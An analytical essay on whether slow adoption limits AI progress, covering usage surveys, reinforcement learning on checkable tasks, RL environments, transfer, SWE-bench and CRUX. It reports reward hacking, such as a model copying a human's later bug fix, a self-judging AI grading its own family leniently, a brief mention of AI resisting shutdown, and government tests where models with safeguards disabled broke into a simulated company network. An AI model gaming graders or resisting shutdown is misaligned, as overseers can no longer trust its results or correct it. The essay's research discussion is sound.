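A single early adopter has a large effect only when its actions affect people who have not adopted AI. Someone who uses AI to make a pathogen or launch a cyberattack can affect them. A law firm that automates all its work does not, at least until its competitors respond. AI research is closer to the pathogen case, because a lab that speeds up its own research can sell the resulting model to everyone else. Whether slow adoption limits AI capabilities therefore depends on how fast the leading labs adopt AI, unless their research has to wait for lessons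 from slower users.

### Access, use and hours

Most people are far behind the leading users of AI. But Narayanan and Kapoor's figure of less than 1% for daily use of ChatGPT's "thinking" models applies only to free users, according to the original statement by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, quoted in Willison (2025). Among subscribers to the Plus plan, the share was 7%. Within days of GPT-5's release, the shares had risen to 7% of free users and 24% of Plus subscribers, but about three quarters of Plus subscribers still didn't use a reasoning model on a given day.

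Narayanan and Kapoor were right to object to a popular chart that shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in about two months. The chart compares ChatGPT with social networks, which are of little use until a user's friends join, and with Spotify, which at first required an invitation. Two months is also too short for people to change how they work. They also said that ChatGPT had apparently only doubled its users in the following year, but that slowdown didn't last if OpenAI has since passed a billion users.

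The best evidence on how much people use AI at work comes from the Real-Time Population Survey, which polls about 5,000 American adults under 65 every quarter. The essay's estimate that AI assisted 0.5–3.5% of working hours in August 2024 comes from an early wave. The figures below combine the survey's latest results, from Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, with earlier ones from The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* and the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026).

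| Generative AI in the United States | Second half of 2024 | May 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults who use it at all | 45% | 62% | 60.8% |
| Workers who use it for work | 33% | 45% | 40.5% |
| Share of work hours spent using it | 4.1% | 6.3% | 5.3% |
| Share of work hours saved | 1.6% | 2.2% | 2.1% |

The 4.1% for late 2024 is above the top of the essay's range, so the researchers probably calculated the two differently, and the difference between 0.5–3.5% and 5.3% is not a reliable measure of growth. On the comparable series, the share of hours rose by about half between late 2024 and May 2026, then fell back in August, when all four measures declined. This counts against Alexander's 2025 remark that such numbers were the lowest they would ever be, though one lower quarter does not prove that adoption has peaked.

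Dividing the share of work hours spent using AI by the share of workers who use it gives a rough estimate of use per user. In August, the average user spent about 13% of their work time using AI, or five hours in a 40-hour week, assuming that users and non-users work similar hours. Time savings come to about two hours per user, but this figure is approximate because people estimated their own savings.

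In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) asked nearly 14,000 workers which of their main tasks they used AI for. They describe adoption as "widespread but shallow". In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI, but for every task, at most 70% of the people who do it use AI. In work with sensitive records, adoption is especially low compared with what AI could apparently do. Researchers who rate jobs by how well AI suits them would predict that 61% of medical secretaries use it, but only 16.8% do. Bick and colleagues suggest that privacy rules and liability hold people back in such work, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account well.

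Some of the other obstacles may fade on their own. People who have used AI for at least six months use it for more of their tasks, and those who use it for one task are more likely to use it for others. Bick and colleagues think workers make a one-time effort to learn how to use AI and then apply it more widely. The historian of technology Lee Vinsel considers this pattern ordinary. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), he argues that a few enthusiasts show others what a tool can do, while most people wait until it is obviously useful. If both Bick and colleagues and Vinsel are right, adoption will keep deepening, though neither gives a date.

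### Frequency, hours or spending

The same economy can look fast or slow to adopt AI depending on whether one counts firms, workers or frequent users. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports the Census Bureau's finding that about 18% of American firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025, and that about 41% of workers used generative AI for work that November. Part of the gap may come from workers who use a chatbot without any decision by their employer, as Alexander's doctors do. In a Gallup poll of 23,717 employees in early 2026, half used AI at work at least a few times a year, but 28% used it at least a few times a week and 13% used it every day, according to The Common Sense's *Half Of US Workers Now Use AI At Work*.

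According to Harvard University's tracker, generative AI reached a given level of adoption at work in a third of the time that personal computers took. Narayanan and Kapoor objected to an earlier version of this comparison because computers were expensive, whereas anyone can try a chatbot for free, and because counting users doesn't measure how much each person uses the technology. Both objections still apply, so the comparison is good evidence that people try AI sooner than they tried computers, but weak evidence that their work changes sooner.

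AI companies' records do not settle the matter either. Bick and colleagues compared their survey with classifications of chats from Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, and found that no two of the four sources closely matched on which tasks people use AI for. More than 15% of ChatGPT conversations were classified as "edit written materials or documents", although only 2.4% of workers are in occupations where this is a listed task. A lawyer who uses AI to polish a brief is doing legal work, but software that classifies the chat from its text alone may record it as editing.

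Alexander objects to counting hours at all. He points out that people spend only a few minutes a week on Amazon, yet it has changed how they shop, and that one session with a chatbot would have been enough to produce a tariff policy. He suggests that what people will pay is a simpler measure of how much AI matters to them. Spending captures the value of a short but important use, and it helps show whether AI companies can afford to train larger models. But a firm can buy licences that its staff hardly use, and a free service can be very useful.

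For the impact claim, hours are the best of the three measures, as long as hours saved are considered too. They come closest to showing how much ordinary work has changed, which is what Narayanan and Kapoor make predictions about. Frequency is useful for seeing whether people have formed a habit, but a quick question counts the same as an afternoon's work. Measured in hours, the change so far is real but modest, and uneven. Scientists used AI for about 10% of their working hours in the second quarter of 2026, up from about 4% a year earlier, according to FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted* (2026), although that series varies a lot from quarter to quarter.

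These national averages cannot test the capability claim. If 10,000 researchers at the leading American labs began using AI for every hour of their work, the national share of work hours spent using AI would rise by less than one hundredth of a percentage point, because the workforce is about 160 million. The survey could not detect an increase that small, even if those researchers were building systems that improved several times faster than before.

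## Training on tasks a computer can check

An AI system can get much better at a task that nobody uses it for, as long as a computer can check whether each attempt succeeded. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017. They write that the program needed little more than a description of a game and enough computing power.

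AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, starting with more or less random moves. Given a position, its neural network produced a probability for each legal move and an estimate of who would win. Before each move, the program used those outputs to search ahead through promising lines of play, and the search usually found a better move than the network's first guess. Training then adjusted the network to bring its move probabilities closer to the search's results and its estimates of the winner closer to the games' actual outcomes. The improved network played the next games. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play*, David Silver and colleagues reported that AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, one of the best chess programs of the time, after four hours of training.

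DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to generate chess games, and AlphaZero played 44 million of them in nine hours. A person playing ten games a day would need about 12,000 years to play that many. AlphaZero learned very little from each game, but it could play so many at once that this hardly mattered. It could do so because a computer can simulate chess perfectly from its rules. Losing a game does no harm, and the rules determine who won, so no person has to judge.

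Narayanan and Kapoor accept all this, and their speed limit doesn't cover tasks like chess. AlphaZero therefore refutes only the broadest version of the capability claim, that every capability has to wait for real use, and not their essay. The remaining question is how much valuable work is enough like chess to fall outside that limit. Since 2024, AI companies have been applying the same idea to far more than board games.

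### Scoring a language model's answers

AlphaZero's method is a form of reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model tries tasks and training adjusts it toward the attempts that score well. Language models can learn this way from verifiable tasks, whose results a computer can check cheaply. A maths question with a known answer is one, and so is a programming job with tests. Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek published a widely used version in 2024, called group relative policy optimization. It works like this:

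1. The model writes several answers to the same question, say eight. It picks its words partly at random, so the answers differ.
2. A program gives each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose two are right.
3. The program compares each score with the group's average. Here the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Subtracting the mean from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives +1.73 for a right answer and −0.58 for a wrong one.
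4. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that the word choices in the right answers become a little more likely and those in the wrong answers a little less likely.

The lab repeats this over many thousands of questions. How much the model learns from each question depends on how many of its answers to that question were right.

| Right answers out of 8 | Mean score | Each right answer gets | Each wrong answer gets |
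|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none to adjust | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | +1 | −1 |
| 7 | 0.875 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | none to adjust |

A rare success gets a large boost, as it should. But if all eight answers fail, every score equals the average, so the model learns nothing from them. The method also gives one score to the whole answer, so a lucky guess gets the same boost as sound reasoning.

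In January 2025, DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model it made by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model (one that had only learned to predict text), without first showing it worked solutions. Simple rules set the rewards by checking the final answer and its format. On the 2024 AIME, an American high school math competition whose answers are all whole numbers, the model's accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Its answers also grew longer, and it rechecked its own work more often. Its output was hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek added some curated examples and further training to make DeepSeek-R1, which scored 79.8% on the AIME and 97.3% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems.

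Newer models have long since passed those scores, but R1-Zero still matters to this dispute because its gain came from questions, answers and computing power, without users. Unlike AlphaZero, which started from nothing, R1-Zero started from a base model that had already learned from an enormous amount of human writing, including a lot of mathematics.

### Building the tasks

To train a model on office work, somebody has to build an environment for it to practise in. Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, gathered accounts from 18 people at AI labs and the companies that supply them. They describe an RL environment as a set of actions a model can take, together with the surroundings those actions affect. An environment might be a copy of Airbnb's website with realistic listings. A task in it might be to find the cheapest two-bedroom flat in a given city for given dates,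 and an automatic grader would check the result. The first environments were for maths and code, but demand has since grown for ones that cover everyday company work, such as filing expense reports, updating customer records and building spreadsheets.

These prices are small for AI labs. A copy of a website costs about $20,000, according to SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm. OpenAI bought hundreds of them for ChatGPT Agent and can reuse them for later models. At that price, 500 copies would cost $10 million. Better copies of complicated products cost more. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees put a good imitation of the messaging service Slack at around $300,000. Individual tasks mostly cost between $200 and $2,000.

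Running the model on a task can cost more than the task itself. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) estimated this cost for the middle of 2026. They assumed that one attempt would take 500,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) at $15 per million, or $7.50. At 64 attempts per task, a lab would spend $480 each time it trained on the task, or $2,400 over five training runs. They concluded that labs would be foolish to economise on the tasks. Their company, Mechanize, sells RL environments, so it had an interest in that conclusion. They also valued computing power at the price xAI charged customers for Grok 4, which may well be more than a lab pays. But the basic point holds at half the price, because a bad task wastes every attempt made on it.

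Bad training tasks are common. The people Barber and Denain spoke to worried most about reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the job. For example, a model asked to fix a bug may look through the project's later history and copy a human programmer's fix. Making a grader robust usually takes many rounds of revision. Even when a model passes the tests without cheating, its program can be much worse designed than others that pass. A grader may therefore check only part of a task, and training will improve that part.

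Tasks also have to be neither too hard nor too easy for the model. Several interviewees wanted the model to succeed at least 2–3% of the time before training on a task begins. At 2%, a group of eight attempts has only a 15% chance of containing at least one success. A group of 64 has a 73% chance, which helps explain why labs run so many attempts. AlphaZero avoided this problem by playing against itself, so its opponent was always about as good as it was. For language models, people need to supply tasks at the right level, and then harder ones once the model has mastered those.

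Experts from outside the labs do much of that work. Mercor, a company that recruits lawyers, doctors, writers and scientists to help train AI, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that build AI models. It pays roughly two thirds of its revenue to its contractors. The Information obtained the financial document containing these figures, and *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026) summarises it in Chinese. In July, Mercor also bought Deeptune, a company that builds RL environments (Riley, 2026, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*).

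This trade weakens the second premise of the capability claim, that AI can learn certain skills only from real use. A law firm never writes down much of what it knows, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out, but a lab can pay a lawyer who has worked there to turn some of it into tasks, even if the firm adopts nothing. The premise is stronger where the expert doesn't know the answer either. No chemist can write a grader that correctly scores whether a new drug will work in patients, because finding that out takes a trial. Real use also makes the tasks better. One researcher told Barber and Denain that task builders need to know how people use the tools, and the coding company Cursor can build tasks from its users' data.

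### The Riemann hypothesis

Computers can check mathematical work unusually well. Mathematicians who use Lean, a programming language for proofs, must state every step exactly enough for a computer to check. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and was the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. It concerns the zeros of a function that describes how the prime numbers are distributed.

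A day later, people who maintain Lean and its shared library of mathematics, Mathlib, certified the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes the checks. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib. Dozens of people compiled the code successfully. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge and Claude had proved was exactly the one in Mathlib, and several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the argument. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports the same result from separate checks on his university's computers. Those checks also confirmed a version of only 76,000 lines, which an Anthropic team and Claude posted five days after the original.

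Alpöge contributed a lot. He had been preparing for this problem since he was a student. He had the idea of combining two approaches that worked together in a simpler "toy" setting, and then steered the work to the corresponding situation in the real problem. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." Claude supplied technical mastery in areas where Alpöge says he has little, and worked out, for instance, how long a chain of constructions the argument needed. They also built on results from OpenAI. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) draws a timeline from Alpöge's note that starts with one of those results on 6 October and ends with the proof on 16 November.

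An expert and an AI proved the hypothesis together in about six weeks. There is no good way to divide the credit between them, but that matters less for the capability claim than the fact that they didn't need schools, companies or even other mathematicians to have reorganised their work around AI. They did need centuries of published mathematics and a library that volunteers had built.

Few people expected the Riemann hypothesis to be solved so soon. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that expert forecasters had put only a 10% chance on AI or anyone else solving another of the Millennium problems, which include Riemann, by the end of the year. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the projected date for Riemann was in the 2040s in July and had moved to 2035 just before the announcement.

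Mathematicians have been much slower to understand the proof. Rubinstein is writing a guide in ordinary mathematical language with the help of three AI systems, but its 265-page second version still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove outright. Alpöge himself released the proof before he had mastered much of the mathematics around it. Although computers verified the argument in a day, mathematicians will need months to learn from it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same pattern in the wider economy.

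We can't tell from the proof how much of Claude's skill came from training on checkable tasks. Practice with a proof checker may have taught it a great deal, but so may the mathematical papers in its training data or its work with mathematicians like Alpöge. Williams also raises the possibility that such skill hardly extends beyond maths and code, so that a model could solve the hardest problems in those fields and still struggle to plan a wedding.

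### Breaking into a simulated company

Computer hacking is also easy to score, because an attacker either gets control of the target or doesn't. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the two OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run without human help, while an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

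Earlier AISI networks had a weakness built in for the models to find. Zero Energy had none, and it followed many of the practices that security experts recommend. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the details:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
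| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

The successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its networks before. As recently as April, AISI had reported the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended network.

Real companies would have been somewhat harder to attack, because nobody was defending the test network and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. AISI also had OpenAI's safeguards against hacking switched off, so the results don't show what an ordinary customer could do. But this makes the results more telling for the claim about capability, because they show that the models' hacking skill is well beyond what OpenAI lets people use.

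As with the Riemann proof, the test measured what the models can do, not where they learned it. OpenAI could have trained them on simulated networks. They could also have picked up much of the skill from ordinary programming, security research on the internet or paying customers' work. A defender of the capability claim could cite the customers' work, but their programming is very different from breaking into well-defended companies, and very few customers can legally have given the models much practice at that.

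### New abilities or better odds?

Reinforcement learning may be unable to teach a model anything it couldn't already do if the model learns only from its own successes. Yang Yue and colleagues tested this in a 2025 paper, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, by giving base models and their RL-trained versions the same problems and many attempts at each. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but given enough attempts, sometimes hundreds, the base models solved more of the problems. Yue and colleagues concluded that training had mostly made the models better at finding solutions the base model could already reach, and had narrowed the range of things they tried.

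Suppose a base model solves a problem 1% of the time. It then has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If training raises the success rate to 60%, the model becomes much more useful, but by Yue and colleagues' standard it has gained no new ability on this problem.

Other researchers soon disputed the result. Xumeng Wen and colleagues pointed out that a model given hundreds of attempts at a question with a whole-number answer will sometimes get it right through bad reasoning. When they counted only answers whose reasoning another language model judged correct, the RL-trained model stayed ahead however many attempts they allowed. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for much longer than usual, on a wider mix of tasks. The trained model solved some logic puzzles that the original model failed on every attempt. That is better evidence of new ability,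 though a finite number of failures can't prove that the original model would never have solved them.

For long tasks, the distinction becomes less meaningful. Suppose a job has twenty steps that must all go right, and that the steps are independent, which they rarely are. A model that gets each step right half the time will finish the job about once in a million attempts. If training raises the success rate on each step to 95%, the model will finish 36% of the time. The original model could arguably already do the job, but too rarely to be useful to anyone who needed it done. All of these experiments also used far smaller models and far less training than the leading labs use now.

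Yue and colleagues' result does cast doubt on whether reinforcement learning can fill a gap in a model's knowledge. A lab can train only on the parts of the world that someone has put into the simulation. If a hospital's nurses have learned to ignore a certain alarm, and neither the base model's training data nor the simulated hospital includes that fact, the model won't learn it, however many attempts it makes.

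### What more computing power buys

AlphaZero also owed its speed to a huge amount of computation, and labs have to decide how much more of it is worth buying. Devvrit Khatri, Lovish Madaan and colleagues studied this in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, in October 2025, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour). They found that a model's success rate in training follows an S-shaped curve that rises toward a ceiling:

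score = start + (ceiling − start) / (1 + (*M*/*C*)^*B*)

*C* is the computing power used, *M* is the amount that delivers half of the possible gain, and *B* sets how steep the curve is. If the score starts at 20% and has a ceiling of 60%, *M* is 1,000 GPU-hours and *B* is 1, the score reaches 40% after 1,000 GPU-hours, 56.4% after 10,000 and 59.6% after 100,000. The last tenfold increase takes 90,000 more GPU-hours and adds about three points. These numbers are illustrative, but Khatri and colleagues could use the early part of a real curve to predict the result of a 100,000-GPU-hour run.

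The philosopher Toby Ord was more pessimistic in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, published the same month. He estimated from OpenAI's charts for its early reasoning models that 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning improved a model about as much as 100 times as much computation when answering. If that ratio had held everywhere, labs would soon have been unable to afford further training of this kind. The results of 2026 suggest that labs found ways around this problem, but don't show how much of the progress came from reinforcement learning and how much from better base models.

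The curve describes one model learning from one set of tasks with one method, so a lab can get around its ceiling by starting a new curve with a better base model or harder tasks. That makes the supply of good tasks important, and people who build environments told Barber and Denain that their main bottleneck is producing more tasks without lowering quality. They said that finding experts is fairly easy, but managing them and checking their work is hard. Money is less of an obstacle. In 2025 Anthropic discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over a year, while OpenAI's projected bill for research computing in 2026 was about $19 billion. Progress on tasks that a computer can check therefore depends on chips, experts and reliable graders, all of which a lab can buy more of.

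## Whether skills learned in the lab carry over to open-ended work

A lab can give a model practice only at tasks that somebody has built, and those tasks cover a small part of what people do at work. How much that practice helps with other work depends on transfer, the improvement on one kind of task that comes from training on another. For example, a mathematics course can make a student better at physics.

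Cotra and Narayanan both treated transfer as a test of their disagreement. Cotra cared less about transfer to tasks like booking flights than about whether it would help an AI make money or keep people from shutting it down. She thinks AI companies hope that after ten million rounds of video games, a system might need only 10,000 examples of real work, instead of ten million, to become a lawyer. A law firm that could offer an AI system 100 client matters a week would need about two years to supply 10,000 of them and about 1,900 years to supply ten million. Without strong transfer, much of the profession would therefore have to take part, rather than one cooperative firm.

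Narayanan said that the most convincing evidence against his speed limit would be a real-world skill that a company had developed entirely or mostly in a lab, such as planning a wedding or drafting a legal complaint after talking to the client. Outsiders can't easily check for this because, as Cotra pointed out, nobody can measure transfer without knowing what a model trained on, and the companies don't disclose that. The cleanest evidence therefore comes from small models that researchers train themselves.

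### Reed's case against the isolated lab

Tom Reed complains that people who stress the importance of diffusion have never clearly explained why superintelligence should have to wait for it, and he tries to do so in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026). He accepts that AI may soon automate AI research, but he doesn't think a data centre cut off from the rest of the economy would then quickly produce superintelligence in every field.

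Reed first argues that AI systems become good at what they can practise, which is why their abilities are so uneven. A model can outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam and still lose at tic-tac-toe. He also cites Mechanize's description of how it builds RL environments, in which one engineer spends about a week on a single failure of a leading model. If skills spread easily between fields, companies wouldn't need to fix failures one at a time, and he thinks they would have publicized the evidence by now.

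The best reply is that a system can also practise learning. *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (2026) describes a model that worked through maths problems over several turns with a teacher who alone knew the solution. Afterwards, the model also made better use of feedback on programming problems. Its first attempts at those problems were no better than before, so only the ability to learn from correction had carried over. Maths and programming are similar, though, and the teacher always knew more than the model.

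Reed then argues that for most work AI has nothing to practise on. The internet is full of writing about how to run a company but has hardly any step-by-step records of people doing it, and better data efficiency doesn't help without examples. He compares learning from such writing to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of chess games. Code is the main exception, because the text of a program is the work itself.

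But a lab does have some records of its own, because an AI company does more than research. It also hires people, negotiates contracts, buys computing power and defends its network. It can give this work to its models and observe the results, and Cotra counts such internal use among the data that are easy to collect. Internal use would teach a model little about surgery, or about Reed's example of which drone design would most help Ukraine. To teach a model those things, a lab would need an outside partner, though perhaps only one. Reed partly concedes this when he suggests that labs may take over industries one by one by running the businesses themselves. So his argument supports the claim that labs need contact with the outside world, but not that they need AI to be widely adopted.

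Simulation could replace some of that contact if it were good enough. Reed doubts that it can be, partly because of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people target it. An isolated lab would have to judge each new model by its own tests. If its automated researchers tried thousands of changes and kept whichever raised the scores, they would increasingly keep changes that exploited flaws in the tests. The lab might then see the scores of a superintelligence without having built one. Reed also argues, borrowing from the economist Friedrich Hayek, that whether a product is any good depends on what millions of people do when it is offered to them, and that until then the information doesn't exist for a simulator to copy.

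Hayek's point also applies to human entrepreneurs, who start companies anyway and adjust to what their customers do. A simulation doesn't have to predict the market if it can teach a model to adjust quickly. Reed answers that a lab couldn't tell a good method of learning on the job from a bad one without a varied set of real problems. But a lab could train a model in some simulated environments and test it in others it has never seen, as in *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026). That would at least show which methods work in unfamiliar environments, even if it didn't show which ones work on real problems.

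Goodhart's law is harder to overcome. Richer simulations and fresh tests reduce the flaws, but a lab can't know how large the remaining ones are without some check against the real world. That check may not take much real use, though. A lab needs about 400 independent cases to estimate a model's success rate to within five percentage points, far fewer than it would need to train the model from scratch on real work. It would also have to keep finding new cases, because a model tuned repeatedly on the same 400 would eventually do well on those cases but little else.

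### What training on mathematics does to other skills

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, compared more than 20 open models trained to reason. Most of the models that did well in mathematics had not improved in other areas. Huan and colleagues suspected that the training method was responsible, so they trained one 14-billion-parameter base model on the same maths problems in two ways. One version imitated a stronger model's worked solutions. The other learned through reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers.

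| Average score on four tests each | Base model | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning (science, code, planning, medicine) | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Tasks that need little reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(Huan and colleagues print 60.0 where the table has 51.0, but their four scores average 51.0.)

Imitation made the model much worse at simpler tasks, such as following instructions. Reinforcement learning improved scores in all three groups of tasks, which supports Cotra's hypothesis. But more than half of the gain in other reasoning comes from one test of planning, where the score rose from 10.7 to 65.4. The imitating model made a similar gain, and the base model may have scored low only because it didn't answer in the expected form. On the other three tests in that group, the average gain was about 9.5 points, compared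 with 26 in mathematics.

None of those tests was very open-ended. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied conversation, where there is often no single right answer. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model in separate runs of 5,000 prompts each. In one run, the prompts were competition maths problems and a program checked the model's answers. In another, they were ordinary chat requests, and a reward model (a network trained to predict which replies people prefer) scored the answers.

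| Test | Base model | Trained on maths | Trained on chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 71.6 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 58.5 | 82.9 | 82.3 |
| Arena-Hard (conversation) | 26.5 | 64.2 | 79.4 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (conversation) | 4.3 | 29.9 | 61.2 |

Training on maths raised the programming score by 24 points, although the problems included almost no programming. It also improved conversation, but much less than chat training did. More training on questions with known answers didn't close that gap. A similar model that other researchers had trained on 46 times as many of these questions scored only 30.3 on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2.

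This supports Reed's view that a model needs practice at the task itself. But the model needed only 5,000 prompts and a reward model for that practice, and a lab can get both without waiting for any institution to adopt AI. The conversation tests are also only mildly open-ended, since another language model judges each reply and bad advice has no consequences.

Skills can also transfer in only one direction. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), a small model gained about 20 points in mathematics whichever of four subjects it trained on, but it hardly improved at logic or puzzles unless it trained on those. One explanation is that the base model had already learned a lot of mathematics, and almost any reasoning practice helped it use that knowledge. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that training agents to answer questions by searching raised their scores in a simulated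 online shop by 7.7 points for a smaller model and 18.5 for a larger one. Some other combinations of training and test environments made agents worse, and agents generally did much better in the environment where they had trained.

Practice in one field often helps in others, but it seldom replaces practice in those fields. The leading labs train far larger models on thousands of environments and may get more transfer, but they haven't published experiments that would let others measure it.

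### Code that passes the tests

Programming offers a direct way to compare a test score with the skill it is meant to measure. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A model solves a problem if its change to the code passes automatic tests. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three of those projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes much as they would review a volunteer's, without being told whether a person or an AI had written each one. The models dated from mid-2024 to September 2025.

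Maintainers don't always agree with one another, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted. The maintainers approved only 68% of these. METR divided each model's approval rate by 68%, which turns a rate of 34% into a score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. Some of the rejected changes were only badly written, but others didn't fix the problem or broke other code.

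Newer models did better with the maintainers as well as on the tests, so Reed goes too far in citing this result as a sign that a lab can raise its scores without producing more work that anyone would accept. Approval may have risen about ten percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, but METR considers the evidence for this weak. When it counted only models that were the best of their time, the difference shrank to four points, well within the margin of error. METR also doesn't claim that the models were incapable of satisfying a maintainer, because they had one attempt each and no feedback, while a human contributor usually gets comments and tries again.

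Automatic graders can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains that some tests in the original SWE-bench were so specific that they could reject correct fixes, so OpenAI made the Verified version in 2024. METR found such a mistake in only one of the 27 problems it checked, so in its sample the tests were mostly too lenient.

The tests therefore exaggerated how useful the models were, but they still tracked real improvement. A lab that wants better graders can pay maintainers by the hour, as METR did.

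### CRUX

Narayanan, Kapoor and their collaborators run CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations), a project that gives AI agents long, messy jobs and examines in detail what they do. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes the first job, which was to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent succeeded with one avoidable human intervention, after it lost track of where it had stored some login details.

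In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the main questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about how the personas of language models are structured and how far people can control them. The other was about detecting when the data in a table no longer resemble the data a model usually handles. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 worth of model use, extra computing power for experiments and access to the web. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions. They gave one a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale of 1 to 6, both clear rejections.

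The agents had little trouble with the engineering, although nine of eleven collaborators had predicted that they would get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken servers and ran hundreds of experiments. Their first ideas were reasonable and resembled the researchers' own. But the agents gave up on their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after testing them on small or artificial datasets. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent. AI reviewers repeatedly judged the drafts too weak, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of trying something new.

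Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw many of the same failures, although this agent used up its $3,000 in just over two days. Two research questions are a very small sample, and no human researcher attempted them in six days for comparison. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. The core team acknowledges that it is known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. Stronger models have come out since.

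The result is awkward for the forecasters, who expect AI to take over AI research, because these agents lacked the judgement it requires. Slow adoption is also a poor explanation for their failure, because AI companies use their models for research every day and employ experts who could tell a model which directions are worth pursuing. If labs can give models plenty of practice at any open-ended work, they can do so for AI research. Kapoor and Narayanan also concede in AI as Normal Technology that open-ended research of this kind may not be necessary for recursive self-improvement.

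The AI reviewers might be one way to provide the practice. They raised many of the objections that the human experts raised later, and Kirgis and colleagues note that a reliable automatic judge of research could make rapid progress possible through reinforcement learning. Their experiment can't establish that such a judge exists, because a reviewer that rejected everything would have been right about both papers. AI judges can also be biased. In *FrontierPhysics* (2026), which tests agents on whole physics research projects, a reviewer running Claude Opus 5.5 graded agents from its own model family more leniently than another reviewer did. Under Goodhart's law, agents trained against a judge like that would learn to raise their grades whether or not their research improved.

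In November, Kapoor and colleagues wrote of a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. CRUX is good evidence of a gap in mid-2026, but it can't show whether the gap is growing until they repeat the research test with newer models, as they plan to.

### The capability-reliability gap

An assistant that books the right flight nine times out of ten can book flights, but few people would let it do so unsupervised. Narayanan calls this the capability-reliability gap. He told Cotra that where agents work well depends largely on how much harm their errors do. A tool that writes a flawed research report wastes some of its reader's time, while a shopping agent that makes a mistake may cost its user money.

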